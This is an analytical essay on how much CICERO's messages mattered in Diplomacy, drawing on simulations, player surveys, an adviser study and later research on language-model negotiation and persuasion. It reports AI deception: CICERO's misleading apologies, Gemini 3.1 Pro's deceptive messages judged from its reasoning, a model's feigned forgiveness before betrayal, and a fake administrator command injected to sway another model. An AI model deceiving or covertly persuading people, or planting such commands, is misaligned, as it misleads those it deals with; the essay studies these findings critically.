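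| CICERO without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not run |
| CICERO, sending no messages | 13.7% | not run |
| CICERO, sending none and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, sending more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1% | not run |

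Messages appear to matter a great deal against imitation agents. When CICERO stopped sending them, its score fell by more than half, to slightly below an equal share, even though it plans far better than its opponents. Diplodocus-High, which also sends no messages, scored only 11.3%.

However, the content of CICERO's messages hardly seemed to affect its score. The experts' ratings suggest that removing the intents should have made the messages worse, but the score rose from 32.0% to 35.5%. It also rose when the developers removed only the nonsense filters. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but one would expect the score to fall if the imitation agents' play depended on whether the messages made sense.

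Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the number of messages. Without filters, more drafts were sent, and a program's score against imitation agents correlated almost perfectly with the number of messages it sent. The imitation agents had learned from human games, in which players send many friendly messages to people they are working with. The agents therefore learned to associate many friendly messages with cooperation, and acted accordingly. Russia's false thanks had misled an imitation model in the same way.

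The imitation agent's results show this even more clearly. It gained about nine percentage points by sending more messages of the same quality, even though it had no planner to make use of the friendships. When it sent none, its score fell to 1.1%. In the training games, a player who writes to nobody has probably lost interest or is about to attack, so the other six agents may have treated the silent agent as such a player.

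For this reason the developers warn against using imitation agents to judge changes in dialogue. The warning also matters for the league results, because the version of CICERO that sent four times as many messages used the same timing rule as the league version. The developers turned the rule off for the basic simulations to make the comparison with imitation agents fairer. With the rule on, CICERO scored 50.4% against imitation agents, compared with 25.8% against people in the league. People were evidently either much harder to persuade or better at the game.

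The volume of CICERO's messages might still have influenced people to some extent. A neighbour who writes every turn and answers quickly is easier to plan with than a silent one, and a hurried player may take attention as goodwill. No experiment with people has varied how much CICERO wrote, so the size of any such effect is unknown. People can also notice when a talkative ally sends nonsense or doesn't keep its promises, which the imitation agents apparently failed to do.

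### Copies of CICERO that barely listen

The result was nearly the opposite against copies of CICERO. Sending four times as many messages raised the score from 14.3% to only 15.7%, a difference within the margin of error. CICERO gave conversation little weight when choosing its own orders, so sending it many friendly messages could not raise the score much.

Dialogue had some value even here. A CICERO that neither sent messages nor took account of those it received scored 10.5% against opponents that talked, almost four percentage points below an equal share. The developers didn't test a version that read messages but sent none against these opponents, so the lower score could come from not sending messages, ignoring those received, or both.

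Replacing CICERO's self-trained value function with one learned only from human games lowered its score by about six points against both kinds of opponent. Removing dialogue lowered the score by less than that against copies of CICERO, but by much more against imitation agents. Whether strategy or talk contributed more in the simulations therefore depended on who the other six players were.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had CICERO play itself, in 180 games. In each game they chose three powers at random that could send messages, while the other four played without any. The three talking powers all used the same kind of message, and each kind had 60 games:

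- **full language**, as CICERO normally writes
- **move content only**, which let through just the information about game actions that their Abstract Meaning Representation parser could extract
- **random messages** from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the game year.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how the kind of message and the choice of power affected a player's final number of supply centres. Among the kinds of message, move content added the most, but only 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues take this 14-fold difference as evidence that tactics drive CICERO's results.

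The ratio of 14 is much less certain than it sounds, because dividing by an estimate that may well be zero can give almost any answer. With the top of the interval, 0.9, the ratio would be about three. The games are consistent with a gain of 0.9 centres, which is nearly a fifth of the 4.9 an average player holds.

France's advantage is also an odd benchmark for the value of talk, because it comes from the map and exists however well people negotiate. In the same researchers' games with human players, people playing France finished with 3.4 more centres on average than people playing Russia, but this does not show that negotiation hardly matters between people.

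The 0.2 measures what sensible messages added over random ones, not what talking added over silence. The set-up also left little room for cooperation. Each talking power could talk to only two others, and talking powers could be as far apart as England and Turkey, which have almost nothing to offer each other early in the game.

Stripping messages down to moves did no harm in these games, probably because a program that plans only the current turn's orders has little use for reassurance, explanations or jokes, though a human ally might miss them. Copies of CICERO also predict one another unusually well because they use the same models, so they have less need to ask what the others will do.

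Wongkamjan and colleagues write that removing some of CICERO's communicative ability did not impair its ability to win. But every player in these 180 games was CICERO, so some version of it was bound to do well. The games show that one CICERO gains little from sending another better messages. Neither kind of simulated opponent can settle how messages affect people, because imitation agents are too easily swayed by them and CICERO is too hard to sway. People may not fall between the two, since a clumsy message to a suspicious person can do more damage than silence, and neither kind of opponent was likely to punish CICERO much for one.

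### The planned games with restricted messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues also planned to test restricted messages on people. In an appendix on future experiments, they describe five to ten more games, set up like their 24 human games except that CICERO could send only information about moves. They wanted to see whether it would still win at the same rate. They give no results.

The games either never took place or remain unpublished, as far as the available records show. Wongkamjan's list of publications from 2025 contains no paper whose title suggests it reports them, and the University of Maryland's page for the project lists only the 2024 study. The page's summary still attributes CICERO's wins to superhuman strategy rather than superhuman communication. That may be right, but the games would have been the most direct test of it with people.

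Ten games would have been too few in any case. If CICERO had won eight of them, the 95% interval for its true win rate would have run from about 44% to 97%, which is compatible with anything from a severe loss of strength to none. With the same share of the seats as in the earlier games, CICERO would win at least eight games out of ten about 15% of the time even if its seats were no stronger than the human ones.

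A better test would put a single CICERO in each game and compare its share of the score when it writes normally, sends only moves, or says nothing. The simulations give an idea of how many games this would take. If the margins that Bakhtin and colleagues report are standard errors, CICERO's score had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points between games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions, researchers would need about 125 games with each, roughly three times as many as CICERO played in the whole league. Counting coordinated supports and returned favours in the same games would also show whether any lost points came from lost cooperation.

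## What players reported and how they used CICERO's advice

Few of the people who played against several copies of CICERO enjoyed talking to it. Wongkamjan and colleagues surveyed the players in their 24 games, all of whom knew that bots were present. Players rated statements from 1 to 5, and most statements received 42 responses. The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

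| Statement | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 22 (52%) | 14 (33%) | 6 (14%) |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 22 (52%) | 8 (19%) | 12 (29%) |
| I was able to make plans with other players | 13 (31%) | 15 (36%) | 14 (33%) |
| AI players communicated transparently | 16 (38%) | 19 (45%) | 7 (17%) |
| Human players communicated transparently | 9 (21%) | 14 (33%) | 19 (45%) |

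Players agreed almost as often that they could make plans with the AIs as with other players, but they disagreed with the statement about AIs much more often. The average rating was 2.6 for planning with AIs and 3.1 for planning with other players. Some respondents may have counted the bots as "other players", in which case the real gap between people and CICERO was probably wider.

The gap on transparency is clearer. Even if nobody agreed with both statements, so that 19 respondents favoured the people and seven the AIs, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 3% of the time. But transparency involves more than honesty, and CICERO broke fewer promises about moves than people did. Players may have been reacting to their own suspicions, or to CICERO's difficulty in explaining why it wanted something.

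The survey did not ask whether players enjoyed talking to one another, so the figure for enjoyment has no human comparison. In an average game, each person had to label about 100 messages from copies of CICERO and 33 from people. This labeling could have made talking to CICERO tedious, regardless of how well it wrote.

### Who answered the survey

Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many different people gave the 42 responses. Some people played more than once, so one person's opinion may be counted several times. The percentages are therefore less certain than if 42 different people had responded, and the 3% figure for transparency is too optimistic. Repeat players may also have skewed the results in CICERO's favor, since people who disliked their first game had less reason to come back.

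If players filled in one survey per game, surveys are missing for 27 of the 69 human seats. Even if all 27 of those players had enjoyed talking with the AIs, the share of players who enjoyed it would rise only to 48%.

Losing probably affected the answers too. People won at most four of the 24 games, and many finished with few supply centres. A player who has spent three hours losing to a group of bots may remember their conversation less favourably, and a player with one unit left has little to offer as an ally. The researchers could check this by comparing the answers of players who did well and players who did badly, but they published only the totals.

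Players knew that some opponents were bots, which makes their ratings harder to interpret. They were rating the opponents they believed to be AIs, and fewer than three in ten thought they could identify them all. A player who took dull or evasive messages as the sign of a bot would conclude that bots were dull and evasive. If players mistook a friendly, talkative copy of CICERO for a human, it might have improved their rating of humans.

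Ratings of each opponent during the game would avoid some of this, because researchers could sort them by who was really playing. In their later games, Gu and colleagues asked players to rate how friendly each opponent seemed, and repeated the survey questions about AI players. Their paper gives no results for either, and summarises only the players' comments on the advice they received.

### Two experts who helped to build CICERO

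Markus Zijlstra and Andrew Goff, both Diplomacy experts, have described what CICERO was like as a player. They co-authored the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, so they know the program well but have an interest in its reputation.

Dharna and colleagues refer to "professional Diplomacy players" in the heading of their chapter on Meta's programs, but Zijlstra is the only player they quote. Much of Zijlstra's admiration is for Diplodocus, which plays without messages. When playing Germany, for example, Diplodocus built fleets, although people usually rely on armies. It also once abandoned England's home centres and later recaptured them. Zijlstra now fights harder for easily defended areas such as Scandinavia when under attack, and credits Diplodocus for the idea.

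Zijlstra's account of CICERO's negotiation is mostly about the silences and the apologies that followed them. Zijlstra does not mention any argument that CICERO made especially well, or any negotiating method that people have since copied from it.

Dharna and colleagues present the silences as a risky strategy that CICERO learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. That explanation doesn't fit CICERO's language model, which the developers never rewarded for winning.

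Goff was more flattering, saying in remarks quoted by Kotaku that many human players soften their approach or start to want revenge, but "CICERO never does that". In a Meta AI video, Goff and Noam Brown discuss how patience, focus and empathy make CICERO an exceptional player. Patience and focus fairly describe a program that replans after every message and does not get tired. Empathy is an overstatement, since CICERO predicted what other players would do but did not separately estimate how they felt.

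Brown qualified the claim about revenge when answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. When nothing CICERO did could change its score, such as when it was certain to lose, its slight preference for human-like moves might lead it to retaliate as a person would. The planning formula suggests that it might also retaliate when doing so would barely lower its score. If people in some position retaliated three times as often as they let the matter go, CICERO would retaliate too, as long as this lowered its final score by less than 0.003 × ln 3, or about 0.3 percentage points.

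### Revenge as a deterrent

Goff treats CICERO's lack of revenge as a strength, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who also plays Diplomacy, argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that it becomes a serious weakness once people know they are facing a bot. Players hesitate to betray someone who might spend the rest of the game retaliating. CICERO sometimes threatened to retaliate, for example by handing its centres to another player, but Mowshowitz thinks these threats were mostly empty.

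An example with invented numbers shows why disclosure matters. Suppose a surprise attack gains 5 percentage points of the final score, and retaliation would lose the attacker 15. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below one third. If people retaliate half the time and CICERO one time in ten, the attack is worthwhile against CICERO but not against people.

- With one unidentified bot among six opponents, the average chance of retaliation is 43%, so attacking an unknown opponent does not pay.
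- Once a player identifies the bot, the chance falls to 10% and attacking it pays.
- With four bots among six opponents, the average chance is 23%, so attacking pays even if the player cannot tell which opponents are bots.

In the league, CICERO could therefore benefit from other people's reputation for revenge without taking any itself. In the later games, it lost much of that protection once players knew that most of their opponents might be bots. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO because it would not hold a grudge, which fits this argument, but nobody has measured how often players attacked it for the same reason.

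The weakness may be smaller than Mowshowitz thinks. In *Facebook AI attains human-level in Diplomacy*, a discussion on the Sufficient Velocity forum, the poster HalaNisu replied that people also threaten revenge far more often than they take it. If people in the example retaliated 20% of the time instead of 50%, attacking would be worthwhile against everyone, and CICERO's restraint would make much less difference.

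### Reactions to a game against six bots

Mowshowitz and HalaNisu both drew on a video in which a professional player called CaptainMeme plays against six copies of CICERO. Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) says that CaptainMeme hardly comments on the AI and treats the game as one against six very good players. Mowshowitz noticed that from spring 1904 CaptainMeme, playing Russia, began asking what a bot would do, and that Russia's position improved considerably.

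Early in the game, CaptainMeme, playing Russia, and CICERO, playing Austria, agreed to stay out of Galicia. When CICERO did not answer Russia's messages one turn, CaptainMeme feared an attack and moved into Galicia first, which probably caused a war that nearly eliminated Russia. Sudden silence from a human player often does mean an attack is coming. Mowshowitz thinks the silence was a bug, because CICERO had no reason to stop talking, whatever it was planning.

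HalaNisu counted about four odd messages in the hour-and-a-half video. Some referred to events that had not happened or accused a player of an attack that was clearly not taking place. In another, France called Italy a weak player although Italy was doing much better. HalaNisu also noticed a bot apologising for not seeing a message in time, and wrote that this might be believable from a person but not from a bot. According to Zijlstra, the same excuse had worked very well on people.

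The two viewers disagreed about CICERO's moves. HalaNisu thought excellent tactics made up for conversation well below a top player's standard, while Mowshowitz called the tactics mediocre and the strategy lousy. Mowshowitz found the messages generic and simple but thought sending so many was an advantage, because online players take a detailed reply as a sign that someone wants to work with them. These judgements come from one game in a format the developers had not designed CICERO for, so the particular exchanges are more useful than the overall verdicts.

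### Nonsense and shallow talk

Some researchers were blunter about CICERO's messages. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating programs, noted that experts had rated about 10% of them as inconsistent with CICERO's plan or the state of the game. Gratch thought this suggested CICERO was "saying a lot of crap". Zhou Yu, who studies dialogue systems, also noticed remarks that did not follow from the conversation. But the experts rated messages before the filters removed the worst ones, so players should have seen fewer mistakes.

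Lee reports a different complaint from Jonathan May, who worked on the 2024 study. May said that CICERO repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its words do not reflect what it is doing. The first claim is a reasonable description of a model trained on old games, but the second is hard to reconcile with May's own study, which detected fewer broken commitments from CICERO than from people.

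Wongkamjan and colleagues call CICERO's communication "more transactional" than that of top human players, who build alliances. They did not measure this directly, and their closest evidence is the survey answers about planning. The description fits CICERO's design, because it planned its messages one turn at a time.

One frequent online player told MetaAI_Official that CICERO still had a long way to go in slower formats, where players need a stronger human connection. The developers had originally aimed for games with 24 hours per turn. They switched to five-minute turns because slow games can take months and they could not collect enough of them. They also said that people in slow games have time to question a bot about its mistakes, which could lead it to make more. Goff added that an AI answering within five minutes at any hour would not feel right, and thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes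 would be the most intense test.

### CICERO as an adviser

Gu and colleagues turned CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS, which showed players the orders and messages that CICERO would have chosen in their place. People may dislike an opponent's messages partly because the opponent is trying to beat them. An adviser doesn't control a power of its own, so players can judge its suggestions with less suspicion. The study's twelve games offer a way to judge CICERO by what people did with its help.

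The experienced players came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments, and the novices from university board-game clubs. Each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player move advice, message advice, both or neither. Message advice covered whom to write to and what to write. The program worked out new advice whenever the player sent a message.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
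|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Novices accepted CICERO's move advice about five times as often as its message advice. Experienced players accepted move advice about twice as often as message advice, but they rejected nearly all of its advice.

These rates probably understate how useful the advice was. Gu and colleagues count 1,070 player turns, about half of which should have included move advice, so there were roughly seven pieces of move advice for each such turn. A player can submit only one set of orders per turn, so they could not have followed several different versions. Experienced players may have had lower rates partly because they sent more messages and so received more versions.

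Comparing moves with messages also puts the messages at a slight disadvantage. A unit has only a few sensible orders, so a player can easily choose exactly what CICERO suggests. A request for support can be worded in many ways, and a player who likes the idea may still prefer other words. For example, CICERO suggested that one player ask about another standoff in Galicia, and the player asked the same thing in a slightly longer sentence.

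A player can accept advice that didn't change their mind. Gu and colleagues measured the overlap between a novice's orders and the advice in two ways. Agreement is the share of orders that match, and equivalence is 1 if all of them match and 0 otherwise. If two of a novice's three orders match the advice, agreement is 2/3 and equivalence is 0.

Average agreement was 80% at the start of a turn and had fallen by 10% by the end, while average equivalence started at 46% and fell by 8%. Gu and colleagues conclude that novices did not follow the advice blindly, which seems right. But it is unclear whether novices had seen the advice before they entered their first orders. If so, many may have copied it and then changed some orders after talking to other players. Otherwise, CICERO was often recommending what they already meant to do.

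### Effects on supply centres

To estimate whether the advice helped, Gu and colleagues used a regression to predict how many supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn, accounting for the player's power, experience and advice setting, and for how far the game had progressed. Receiving both move and message advice had the largest positive coefficient, and move advice alone had a slightly positive one. The coefficients for no advice and for message advice alone were negative.

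The effects were small. The coefficient for no advice was about −0.05 centres per turn, which would add up to 0.7 centres over 14 turns if it accumulated. Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and an effect of that size could easily be chance. As a rough guide, if the change in a player's centres has a standard deviation of 0.8 per turn, the average for a quarter of the 1,070 turns has a standard error of about 0.05.

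The negative result for message advice alone is therefore weak evidence that CICERO's suggested messages hurt players. The regression also credits each turn's gain or loss to the advice given in that turn. A good message might win an ally who helps two game years later, when the player is receiving no advice. Move advice tends to help sooner, so this method favours it.

Gu and colleagues also report that only one novice lost all their centres in the five games where novices received both kinds of advice. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. They take this as a sign that advice lets novices compete with experienced players. This is encouraging, but no group of novices played whole games without advice. If each game had one novice, with the usual chance of elimination of about one in two, luck alone would produce at most one elimination among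 the five about 19% of the time. Beginners would presumably do worse than average without help, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### What players changed in the messages

Gu and colleagues argue that many of the players' own messages were minor variations on CICERO's suggestions. They measured the overlap with SMATCH, scored here from 0 to 1. The request about Galicia scored 0.74. But their examples show how misleading the measure can be. One novice ignored a suggestion to warn Turkey about a Russian attack and instead told Turkey about a plan to hold Marseilles. Those two messages have almost nothing in common but scored 0.55, nearly the same as a pair in which both messages refused a request for the same reason (0.56).

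Players found CICERO's message advice useful for quick, simple communication, and some regretted not using it more. It was less helpful when they needed to discuss a specific plan, and it often did not suit their alliances. Experienced players found that the move advice often matched their own ideas and sometimes offered interesting new ones. They also found that it could be short-sighted in complicated positions because it did not consider how allies would work together. Sometimes CICERO recommended moves hostile to someone the player was trying to ally with.

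In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. When Russia asked about the attack, CICERO suggested replies that shifted the blame. The player ignored them and asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the province.

Experienced players also added things CICERO had left out. CICERO advised one player, as England, to tell Russia that an army might cross the sea but that England would stay out of the Barents Sea. The player instead explained that the crossing would save England's fleets for a fight with France. CICERO advised another player, as Germany, to refuse Italy because Germany had to keep France out of Burgundy. The player gave the same reason, but apologised and offered to help on the next turn.

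## Text comparisons and persuasion trials with later language models

CICERO's 2022 language model had 2.7 billion parameters, and its planner chose orders for only one turn at a time. Some of its social weaknesses may therefore be specific to CICERO. A newer model could probably explain its suggestions better, but players might distrust it just as much once they knew it was a bot. The best test would be games of Diplomacy between people and newer models, but nobody appears to have published any in 2026. The closest evidence comes from models' replies to old Diplomacy messages, games between models, a simpler game against people, and trials of persuasion outside games.

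### What successful players write

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues labelled the messages in 4,000 webDiplomacy games, chosen to include several experienced and reliable players, for eight tactics. To look for links between people's messages and their results, they compared each player's use of a tactic with the number of supply centres the player gained or lost that year.

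| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses plans or goals for a move | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 |
| Shared information | Passes on something about a third player's moves | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Justifies a move or speculates about one | 0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret about a past move | 0.18 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
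| Reassurance | Supports the recipient's confidence in their position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | Gives the sender's opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

A small language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the messages using written definitions and examples. To check it, three of the researchers also labelled 128 messages. Their agreement with one another was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The model agreed with the researchers moderately well, and better than paid crowd workers had.

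A correlation of 0.24 is modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in players' gains, and it doesn't show that talking about moves helps a player win centres. All eight correlations are positive, which suggests they partly reflect how much a player writes. Someone with six units and a willing ally has more to discuss than someone with one unit left. Success can also cause friendliness, as when Russia writes warmly to Turkey because their joint attack is going well.

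Li and colleagues tried to separate tactics from sheer volume with a regression that accounted for the length of players' messages. Game moves and rapport still had positive coefficients (0.54 and 0.51), but reassurance, shared information and personal thoughts now had negative ones. These numbers are hard to interpret, because the regression lets the effect of each tactic vary with length:

effect of one more use = β₁ + β₂ × tokens,

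where tokens are words or parts of words. The published coefficients are the β₁ terms. Unless the researchers centred the token counts first, β₁ gives the effect for a player who wrote nothing at all.

The researchers also compared the winner of each game with a randomly chosen loser when both held the same number of centres. Winners used the tactics more often, most clearly at five and six centres, where the gap was 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. So the difference was not just due to winners holding more centres. But a player with six centres and a loyal ally is in a better position than one with six centres and no ally, and will probably write more too. To test whether rapport helps players win, researchers would have to randomly assign some players to be friendlier.

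### Replies by three small models

The same researchers then gave language models 1,000 negotiation periods from these games and had them write one player's next reply. They used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), a version of Llama 3.1 trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral (24 billion parameters). Magistral is about nine times the size of CICERO's language model, but all three models they tested are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

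Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to the human players', and the imitation of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it. All three models offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than people did. They also rarely joked, teased or admitted they were unsure, while human players often hedged their proposals or went back to old agreements.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. For each tactic, the researchers gave a reply 1 if it used the tactic and 0 if it didn't, then divided by the number of sentences. A person who writes only "Sorry about Sweden" scores 1 for apology, while a model that apologises just as clearly in a five-sentence reply scores 0.2. If the models wrote longer replies than people, this would lower the models' scores on every tactic. Personal thoughts were also among the hardest tactics to label reliably.

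Li and colleagues next trained the models on 18,420 human messages from periods in which the sender had gained centres. This made all three models' messages more like those written by people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The model whose messages had been least human changed most. Reassurance and personal thoughts were still less common than in human messages.

It is unclear whether this would make the models better negotiators, because none of them played a game. CICERO had learned from almost 13 million human messages, and people still followed its new suggestions only about half as often as one another's, so sounding like a Diplomacy player evidently isn't enough. If the negative coefficient for reassurance is real, copying people's use of reassurance more closely might even do harm.

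### Models that persuade other models

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets general-purpose language models play full games, including negotiation, without special training. To test persuasion directly, they set up a position from 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in a single negotiation period.

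Turkey had to use one assigned method: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy or an appeal to fairness. In a sixth version, it could insert a fake administrator's command into its messages. The researchers ran 20 trials of each method with each of three models as Turkey. The small model Mistral-Small played the other powers. After the talks, each power rated its relationship with Turkey on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. The researchers counted any move away from "enemy" as a success.

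Lying and apologising worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness, which had very little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders. GPT-4.1-mini had almost no effect unless it used the fake command, which succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest method and shifted relationships more than twice as far.

This result is weak evidence about how people responded to CICERO's apologies, which one of its developers thought worked surprisingly well. Mistral-Small gave way to a fake command, so it is a poor substitute for a suspicious human player. It may have the same weakness as the imitation agents in CICERO's simulations, which rewarded friendly messages almost regardless of their content. The experiment also measured only declared attitudes, and a power could upgrade Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and attack it on the same turn.

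Duffy and colleagues also found tentative evidence that good relationships can hold a player back. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 each played France against six copies of a weaker model. A player's score was the year it survived to plus its number of centres, with a bonus for winning early. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with negotiation (p = 0.79) and by 3.1 points without it (p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that o3, which stayed on good terms with others even when it held many centres, was reluctant to take centres from its allies.

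The difference between the two leads could easily be due to chance. Their p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points, so the difference of about 2.5 points has a standard error of 2.8.

### People against newer models in a simpler game

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a newer version of the CICERO games, uses a simplified form of Risk. Each of the four players has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions of a small map. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. Players can promise anything, and nothing enforces the promises. They can also send troops to help an opponent, much as a Diplomacy player can support someone else's unit.

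Forty students and faculty members from one university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents drawn from six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The researchers then had models play one another from the same starting positions to see how a model would have done in the human's place.

| | People | Average of the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
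| Offers accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People did well here, although CICERO had easily beaten human players in Diplomacy. The strongest models played about as well as people, and the weaker ones did worse. People bargained harder than the models and gave away much less. They also closed fewer deals. The paper gives two different figures for their rate, 73.5% and 83.5%, compared with 94.0% for the average model.

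O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that people were significantly less reliable partners holds only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the gap between people and the average model could be chance (p = 0.43). The models' figures also come from games without people, so they don't show whether a model would keep its promises to a human ally.

Models that kept their agreements could still be dishonest. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than any other player, but the researchers read its private reasoning and judged that it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations. In CICERO's games, a low count of broken commitments could also hide false assurances of friendship.

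Some of the models' deceptions lasted many turns, which CICERO's planner could not have arranged. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance and used Blue's support. Ten turns after the false forgiveness, Yellow betrayed Blue and won. This is only one example, but it shows that an AI negotiator need not treat each turn's promises separately.

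Talking also mattered more than it had between copies of CICERO. When the researchers barred one model from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Telling a model to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, and telling it to bargain harder raised it to 30.9%. These results come from games among models, which might be easier to exploit than people. The researchers had also designed the game to reward negotiation and require less tactical skill than Diplomacy, so one would expect talk to matter more.

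### Arguments that change people's opinions

Outside games, newer models are very good at persuading people in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was human.

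The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had paid time for research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

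The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

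Diplomacy imposes a similar limit because players have little time to read. At 240 words a minute, a player would need more than seven minutes to read one 294-word reply from each of six opponents, and a blitz negotiation lasts five minutes. A newer model could still give a better short reason than CICERO, but the experiment suggests it would be about as persuasive as a skilled person rather than much more so.

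Opinions are also easier to shift than plans. Hackenburg and colleagues point to an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found that an AI's effects on attitudes can differ from its effects on behaviour. Information-dense conversations, which work best on attitudes, were less effective at getting people to act. The donations do show an effect on behaviour, but at most £1 was at stake.

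Much of the effect on opinions also faded. Among people resurveyed after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Fading matters little for a single move in Diplomacy, because a suggestion has to last only until orders are due. It could matter for an alliance that has to survive several game years of offers from other players.

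In a second trial, the chatbot's persuasiveness depended heavily on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

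Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the political danger because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Diplomacy removes this obstacle because every player has to discuss moves every turn. CICERO's league games were also covert in a different way, since players didn't know it was a program but did know that its messages were meant to get something from them.

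People can even be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with participants about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine.

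This is nearly the reverse of the disclosed games with CICERO, where players suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected people. The difference probably lies in what the AI stood to gain, since CICERO might gain a supply centre by persuading a player, while a chatbot gains nothing when someone decides to exercise in the morning. Diplomacy players also had a good reason to argue with CICERO, because they needed its support orders. People therefore don't seem to bring a fixed distrust of AI to every negotiation.

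### Passing as human under questioning

Newer models can pass a much harder test of humanlikeness than CICERO faced in the league, where players had no reason to look for a bot. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. A judge guessing at random would choose the program half the time.

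Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They took the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the human in 56%. The figure for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%, which shows that the judges could recognise an obvious machine. Judges in this design can't score well by calling everyone a bot, as players could in the disclosed games with CICERO.

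Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5's figure fell to 36%, and it did not pass.

The judges' methods would probably have exposed CICERO quickly. In 61% of games they made small talk, asking about things like a witness's job or day, and CICERO's filters blocked many personal topics. The most accurate judges said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, and CICERO, which had learned to discuss Diplomacy, would have had little basis for a reply.

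However, the typical game in this test lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. People in the disclosed games received about 25 messages from each copy of CICERO over several hours and could compare those messages with its moves. GPT-4.5 might pass for human in that setting too, but it would have to keep track of its alliances and avoid suggesting impossible orders. Duffy and colleagues found that the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders from the general-purpose models they tested.

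Making an AI seem more human can also make it less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write short, slow replies, participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

### Promises from a rival

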